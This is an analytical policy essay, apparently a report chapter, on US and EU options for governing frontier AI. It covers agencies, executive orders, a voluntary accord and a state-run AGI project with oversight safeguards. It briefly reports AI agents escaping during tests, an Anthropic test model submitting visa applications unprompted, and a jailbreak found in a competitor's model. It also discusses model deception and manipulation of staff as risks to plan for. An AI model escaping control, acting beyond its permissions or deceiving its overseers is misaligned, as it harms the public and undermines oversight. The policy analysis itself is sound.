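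Another part of OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by proposing that federal agencies be barred from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model early could therefore lose government customers. But this rewards a company for completing the evaluation, whatever the result. Khan also acknowledges that OpenAI's approach avoids letting one official decide what the public may use. If a government could delay a model indefinitely by failing to test it, it could block the model without ever having to justify the decision.

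A bill now before Congress would fix only half of the problem. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government did not finish its review in time.

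Rasser doesn't say what should happen when a routine 30-day review runs late. Under ARI's proposal, if the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment would stop until they settle it. That default seems right for the few abilities that could cause mass casualties, but applying it to every disagreement would give the regulator a great deal of power to delay.

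### What Europe's AI Office can already do

The European Union already has a body with many of these powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists its powers in order of severity. The Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself with access that may include source code, and finally require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For withholding information or access, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million.

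These powers go well beyond those in OpenAI's plan and the Federation of American Scientists' memo. They resemble ARI's, except that the AI Office has no special procedure for a 72-hour emergency. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough.

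In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office labeled the requests "Simple request for information" but that they were harder to answer than the label suggests.

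The summer's escapes by AI agents were a harder test. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that Brussels had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed reports, as the law requires, but the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

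Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. The law has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission has so far sent only questions, but Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, say it plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January.

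Four months is too short to judge the office, but its experience suggests that a right to demand information is much less useful without people who know what to ask. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Rasser would start with an American agency and then extend the system to other countries. Allies would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common testing standards, and much later align their export controls. He would start with an existing network of ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allies would gain a view into the American models they already depend on, and companies would face fewer duplicate tests. He assumes that most allied testers lack the access and staff to review frontier models, but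 the UK's AISI is better funded than its American counterpart, so at present mutual recognition might mean the United States relying on British tests as often as the reverse.

### Capture, and Rasser's reply

The most common objection is that the companies would end up controlling their regulator. They have the money and most of the expertise, and they offer the jobs that the regulator's staff will want next.

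Rasser replies that the government is more exposed to capture without an agency. By his account, the June order began when Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak in a competitor's models and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Officials then acted in private, without independent validation or a public written record. If private, unchecked corporate claims can decide what the government does, companies already have the influence critics fear. An agency would at least have to test the claim and write down what it found.

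This is a good answer to the view that doing without an agency limits industry's influence. Rasser also claims that an agency's risk of capture is "strictly less", but he doesn't show this. Khan describes a form of capture that Rasser's example doesn't cover. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measurements with the companies, partly from their own data. Whoever shapes the tests helps decide what counts as dangerous, even if a public body signs the final document. The agency could then officially approve standards that suit the industry, which Khan considers worse than having a more modest body without that authority.

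An agency needs both Rasser's protections, which deal mostly with people and money, and Khan's remedies, which deal with the tests. Rasser proposes cooling-off periods before staff change sides, rules on conflicts of interest, several competing outside evaluators, and public funding. Khan wants published methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say over the text.

The agency should probably also do most of the testing itself at first. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly, whereas private auditors would depend on the companies for fees. ARI agrees, and would use private examiners only when there was too much work for government staff. The examiners' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.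 Anthropic's draft bill is looser and would let labs pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### A director whom the president can dismiss

Protecting the agency from politicians is harder. Rasser concedes that many people in AI safety think CAISI is too politicised to be a credible regulator, and he relies partly on fixed, staggered terms to change that.

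Those terms may now protect very little. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the same probably holds for other commissions with executive power, which includes enforcing the law against private parties. An agency that orders a company to withdraw a model is using that power. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI agency could not claim.

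Congress could also require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of commissioners present, or a supermajority vote that needs support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a problem for an agency that has 72 hours to assess a threat.

Written findings and court review don't depend on who runs the agency, so those parts of Rasser's design still work. They are better at stopping an agency from doing too much than at making it do enough. A developer can challenge an unjustified order in court, but nobody can easily make a director issue an order that the president doesn't want. This constitutional problem is specific to the United States, and Parliament could give the head of a British agency firmer protection.

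The main frontier-safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, offers even less insulation. The commerce secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and would also decide on emergency orders. The LessWrong forum post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the bill creates the under secretary's office in one line of its definitions, without requiring Senate confirmation or providing special hiring powers or authorised funding. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year.

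### One body, one mistake

OpenAI opposes a "single institutional gatekeeper" and wants outside researchers and testers to see models before or alongside the government. A lone agency may have blind spots that nobody else is in a position to correct.

The law could make this worse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one, renewable on new evidence. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and no other department could suspend one. Such rules would stop several departments from improvising at once, which is what Rasser wants. But if the secretary misjudged a threat, no other department could act in the secretary's place.

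It would be safer to let many people raise an alarm while only one body issues orders. The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this by requiring the largest developers to hire independent assessors, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. ARI would add legal protection for whistleblowers.

A single agency would not help with dangers outside its remit. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both cover models trained with around 10²⁶ operations or more. The protein-design tools whose redesigned toxins got past DNA screening in 2025 would almost certainly fall below that threshold, so the health or science departments would still have to watch for them.

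### Can it move fast enough?

Rasser argues that the agency could finish a review in 72 hours, even though developers test their own models for months, because it would only be checking a specific claim, using what it had learned about the model before release. This is plausible for a jailbreak, which testers can try themselves, but less plausible for signs that a model is deceiving its developer. It wouldn't work for a model the agency had never tested.

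Building the agency would take a long time. Khan compares AI incident reporting with reporting under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would give its new office 180 days to write several sets of rules.

Congress also has to pass legislation first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan AI package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The bills assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The committee's text of H.R. 9363 would write a Center for AI Security and Innovation into law inside the Commerce Department.

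Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. In its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for frontier-safety rules but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. People with the same motive would presumably resist a single agency.

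Khan worries most about the order in which Congress acts. Congress can override state AI laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal tests meant to replace them may take years to develop. California's law is already in force, so a badly timed statute could leave the country with less regulation than it had before. ARI's plan would avoid this by letting compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

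## The case for voluntary cooperation with developers

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so American developers still work under arrangements the president made by executive order or by agreement with them. Supporters of voluntary cooperation would mostly keep it that way for now. They accept that frontier models can be dangerous, but they think a government that legislates before it understands the danger will probably regulate the wrong thing. They also think officials will learn more by working with the companies than by policing them.

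### Why the administration prefers agreements

Early rules can go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan, for example, both use a threshold of about 10²⁶ training operations. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) explains how that threshold fails. A developer can arrange its training to stay under it, better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and cheap extra training can add dangerous abilities later. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant and critic of the administration, would still keep such a number as a first screen. But her examples help the case for voluntary cooperation, because a number that Congress writes into law may take another law to change.

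A licensing body could also abuse its power. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Both men were talking about the administration's voluntary scheme, however, so their warnings count against informal pressure as much as against licences.

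The Trump administration talks most about China. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the premise of the administration's July 2025 plan, that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies would not invest if they needed approvals from 50 states.

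When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said this resulted from America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that K3 rivalled more expensive American systems. Sacks's explanation is hard to believe, since the government had only begun holding up American releases that summer and Moonshot must have started work on K3 earlier. Still, a month's delay does more harm and improves safety less when a rival is close behind.

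Cooperation also lets officials see models early. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements did not require a law, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". If so, the agreements depend partly on the threat of compulsion and might weaken if the government permanently ruled it out.

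### Five tests for a policy nobody will regret

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, has tried to work out which policies make sense while the risks remain uncertain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were responding to AI company employees who had asked governments to "pace" frontier development. (This is Saif Khan, not the Khan who criticised OpenAI's blueprint.) They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. What worries them is AI that automates AI research, because it could speed up progress with little warning, so they want the government to prepare. They propose that any measure should:

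- target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

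The recommendations cover seven areas, from the government's own expertise to diplomacy. The first is for companies to publish what they know about the automation of AI research, including how far they have got and what has gone wrong. Fist and colleagues would not make most of this compulsory. They note that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and they hope that employees and industry bodies can restore that openness. This request easily passes all five tests, but companies can ignore it. They stopped publishing in large part because of competition, which has since increased.

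Second, Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress pass a law requiring developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. They cite the FRONTIER Act, which would extend to models that a company uses only internally. The act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

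Even people who distrust regulators and worry about losing to China don't think voluntary disclosure is enough. Fist and colleagues differ from the administration mainly on this point. Neither would require a licence to develop AI, but Fist and colleagues would use the law to make sure the government knows what is going on.

### Resilience instead of gates

An approval requirement for AI development restrains only the developers subject to it, but a hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its computers is safer whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Some supporters of a light approach therefore want the government to put most of its effort into helping society withstand attacks and recover from them. Fist and colleagues make resilience one of their seven areas.

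The administration's main AI security order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, gives this work a prominent place. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts with the defence of government computers. The order also directs CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

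The Treasury, with the National Security Agency and CISA, was to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It would coordinate the search for flaws, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. This is a sensible response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order. In April, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, far more than their maintainers could fix at once.

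In July the government announced the Gold Eagle Initiative, which uses frontier AI to help public bodies and companies share information about threats and fixes, according to the National Law Review. The United States and its allies also shortened their advice to organisations. Their May guidance listed 122 best practices, while the follow-up named five priorities, such as faster patching and replacing or protecting old systems.

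Funding is a weak point. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A software company can patch a browser in days, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly, and it isn't clear what resilience to a loss of control would involve. Early access to a model helps defenders largely because they can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, so a short delay before release can be part of resilience.

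### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for new models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting other agencies, develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
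2. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is still building is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
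5. The developer releases the model more widely. It needs no permit, and the order states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance.

In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that. News reports often describe the period instead as a review before public release.

The length was a compromise between a draft that gave the government up to 90 days and companies that pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Sacks called the president to warn that the measure would slow innovation, and the White House abruptly dropped a signing planned for May. After the shorter version came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right".

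The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so they would miss a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Supporters of light rules say that early legislation focuses on the wrong things. This order has a similar fault, because officials wrote it in the weeks after one alarming model appeared and built it around what that model could do. However, the president can amend an order much faster than legislators can amend a law.

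The government was already influencing releases before the framework was due on 1 August. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing a model that summer, and it first opened GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Officials can therefore get results without a licensing law. But OpenAI objected that the intervention was excessive for the problems found, and Anthropic said the same of the export-control order it faced in June. Industry leaders complained that the government was making up the rules as it went along.

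### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, is not among them. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

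- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

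The accord is broader than the executive order. It mentions biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and the companies promise that their models will not hack into systems "in unintended ways". It resembles the three lines of defence that Ord proposed for the British government, with the board on top, except that each company would choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

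The September text set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

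The commitments set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. The auditors will also arrive a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. Each company writes its own standards, so two companies could both pass with very different safeguards. Still, the companies went from a one-page promise to dated commitments in just over nine weeks, and few bills move that fast.

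### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that arranged the December meeting has no statutory powers, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members.

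The Force's charter calls for dealing with AI threats without overregulating, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By the end of its 120-day term, on 12 February 2027, the Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities, review existing laws and recommend what the federal government should be responsible for.

Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate group on carrying out the accord. Michael's committee, which may matter most, is designing a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders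 warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

According to CNA, Sacks will lead the Force's risk study. He knows the industry well, but he also lobbied against an order that was entirely voluntary for companies. Critics will therefore say he had made up his mind beforehand if his study finds that the risks are modest, but he will be unusually persuasive if he finds that they are serious.

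### Five questions about a secret framework

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but she objects that the review under Executive Order 14409 depends on officials' discretion, because the White House decided to keep the framework secret. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | Position in August 2026 | What De Mooy wants |
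|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Secret tests and a secret threshold | Public categories of dangerous ability and a public standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict the answer before training ends |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no clear start and no rule on extensions | A fixed maximum, then release unless the government cites a legal power and gives its reasons |
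| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations, with no public criteria | Public criteria for choosing them |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order provides no appeal | Written reasons, a path out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn? | Very little | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

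There are real reasons to keep the tests secret. If they became public, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the United States. De Mooy concedes most of this. She would follow the example of export control, where the government has long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. But the reasons for secrecy do not seem to apply to her fifth question, since a yearly count of reviews would not help anyone cheat on a test.

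De Mooy's rule on time limits is more debatable because, by default, a model could be released untested if the government's evaluators ran late, a weakness Khan criticised in OpenAI's blueprint. De Mooy would let the government keep restricting a model if it could name a legal power to do so, but Executive Order 14409 creates no such power.

### Outside assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a memo that tries to fix the order rather than replace it. The main problem it identifies is that the NSA both helps write the benchmarks and decides which models exceed the threshold, so no outsider with technical knowledge can catch a mistake. A mistake would either delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one out without safeguards. Developers also have less reason to volunteer for tests when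 they can't tell whether the government treats every company alike.

The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do the testing. These non-profits already do secret work for the government. A developer would give its model to one of them, which would run the classified tests on isolated computers and report whether the model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The memo suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

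These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, which is an advantage over the auditors in the accord. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to call its sponsor's benchmark badly designed, and Anthropic, given its dispute with the Pentagon, might not see such a centre as neutral. The proposal would do more to improve the technical work than to free the decision from politics.

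The memo also recommends that NIST, the federal standards body, publish criteria for trusted partners after a public consultation. Early access to the best models is commercially valuable, and without criteria it may go to companies with good connections. This has some precedent in the cyber defence partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without clear rules for joining. The first members were mostly large firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join. A small water company may need early warning more than any of those three. Publishing criteria looks like the easiest of the reforms to adopt, since it would reveal nothing about the tests.

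### Can anyone enforce the accord?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, had welcomed the June order as a step forward but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government must be able to block a dangerous release. The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the order could fail: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find problems.

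Clayton answers that the country already has consumer-protection and product-liability laws, and a Justice Department to enforce the law. Clayton has a point, since the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, and a company that announced an audit and never held one might face a case. But the accord makes so few specific promises that it would be hard for a company to break.

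The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in October. Its founding memo focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also absorbed the team that challenges state AI laws, some of which bind developers more tightly than any federal rule.

Clayton also compares AI with aviation and with finance, where he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He says the government promoted both industry and safety in those fields. It did so through compulsory rules. An airliner needs a government certificate before it can carry passengers, and a company must make disclosures before it sells shares to the public. His examples show that regulation need not kill an industry, which is closer to his critics' view.

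Other defenders appeal to the companies' own interests. A developer whose agents break into a hospital will lose customers and may bring on the legislation it fears. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant step that every major American lab had committed to controls and audits. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so defenders can present it as a trial run for a statute.

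One middle course is a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs under government supervision. In July the administration was considering one modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokers under the SEC, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set one up. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA is also not fully voluntary, because the law requires most brokers to join.

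Reputation and fear of legislation probably keep the best-known companies fairly honest, but they work less well in a close race. A company that gives the government 30 days for review, pays for a demanding audit and reports every incident loses time to a rival that does the minimum, so the present scheme does poorly on the Institute for Progress's test about cautious companies. A short review that applied to every developer would be fairer to the careful ones, even if the government could not block a release.

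The accord's January deadlines will at least show whether all six companies do what they said they would. The Super Intelligence Force will then have 12 days left to check, unless Trump extends its term.

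## The case for a state-run AGI project, and the case for limiting the state

Departments, a national agency and voluntary agreements would all leave private companies to build the most capable AI. Supporters of a state-run project think AGI is too dangerous to leave to companies and want the government to build it. Others fear a government with AGI more than they fear the companies, and want the law to limit what the state may build, use and order.

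### Why a government might build AGI itself

The idea of a state-run AGI project appeals to people with little else in common. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in early 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according to a Fortune article quoted on SoylentNews.

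One argument for a single state-run project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights. A single project would have the government's best protection and fewer security systems for a thief to attack. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a research note, points out that it would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The government could also protect several companies without owning any of them.

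Another reason for a state-run project is the race between companies. Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping work and keep to it without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

A state-run project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining every American company's chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause. Forethought adds that competition helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

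The democratic argument for a state-run project is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that might harm millions, with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The comparison is a good argument against leaving the decision to one executive, but a poor one for nationalisation, which could hand the decision to one president. The Manhattan Project was also secret, so voters had no say in it until after the government had used the bomb.

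A president might be able to start a state-run AGI project without a new law. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. The government could direct so many advanced chips to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether it could use the act this way without Congress or the courts. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, a move Fortune described as a possible "soft nationalization".

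### Three priorities and seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. She asks what a project would need if it did, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Her paper promises four priorities but sets out only three:

- **Find out how hard alignment is.** Researchers disagree about whether it will be easy or impossible. The project should track problems such as deception and jailbreaks, and check whether the fixes still work as models grow.
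- **Keep the option of stopping.** If the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time, the leaders must be able to give up the goal of building it quickly.
- **Plan for what happens after AGI.** The leaders need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence, and without provoking an attack or taking away other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this may be impossible, in which case she would turn to diplomacy.

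Each of the seven safety features deals with a particular way the project could go wrong.

| Feature | How it would work | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and urgent reports to the leadership, and protection for staff who dissent | Leaders learn of a danger too late, or staff keep quiet about it |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training; longer pauses need senior approval | Work continues because nobody present has the authority to stop it |
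| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or forbid the riskiest steps | Ambition or military pressure overrides technical advice |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialist auditors test the safeguards; a separate team estimates the danger | Safeguards only appear to work, or managers shade the estimates to suit their plans |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises, separately from the builders | The project takes risks to win a race it has misjudged |
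| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Rivals want to stop but can't trust each other to do so |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI researchers get and how far they speed up the work | Research outruns the people reviewing it |

Technical staff would report on a regular schedule, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping work. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A worker who disagreed with a decision could take the case to a panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous,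 and could appeal the panel's ruling.

A worker could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The worker might have to justify the halt within an hour, and the board would decide whether a long pause should continue. A saboteur could abuse this procedure, but the need for senior approval would limit the damage. The president could also order a halt through the same colleague, since the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

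The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before training, after the first stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and before anyone gave the model new permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

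Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an AGI board with authority from Congress to forbid a large training run or a risky internal use. The Manhattan Project had no comparable board. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee, but they were not full members and the committee could ignore them. Appointments to the AGI board would be modeled on those to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations about nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members to that board, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate confirms them.

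Existing federal auditors probably couldn't judge whether the project's safety methods worked. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, can demand records and issue subpoenas, but few of their staff understand frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who tracked spending on rebuilding Afghanistan, with technical staff who would try to make the project's safeguards fail.

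The risk-monitoring team would have the narrower job of estimating, at each checkpoint, the probability of catastrophe if the project went ahead. It would have no part in deciding whether to proceed. In a 1983 report mainly about hazardous chemicals, the National Research Council warned that combining the two jobs can distort the estimates. It did not recommend separate staffs, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway and arrange regular meetings. That seems right here, since managers who feared losing to China would have a strong motive to find the risk acceptable. But a separate team would still lack a reliable method for making these estimates, because nobody has one.

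The geopolitics division reflects another lesson from the 1940s. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had accepted too much risk because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The verification project has a more hopeful precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union, still rivals, jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. For AI, researchers might build chips that won't run computations forbidden by a treaty, though RAND expects such chips to take several years.

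If automating research made progress 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore set a hard limit on the speed-up.

She acknowledges that a project that followed her rules would probably have to delay AGI, because researchers can't yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She thinks it should accept the delay. But the commission that proposed a new Manhattan Project wanted to race, and a president who shared that aim would be tempted to drop the features that slowed the project down.

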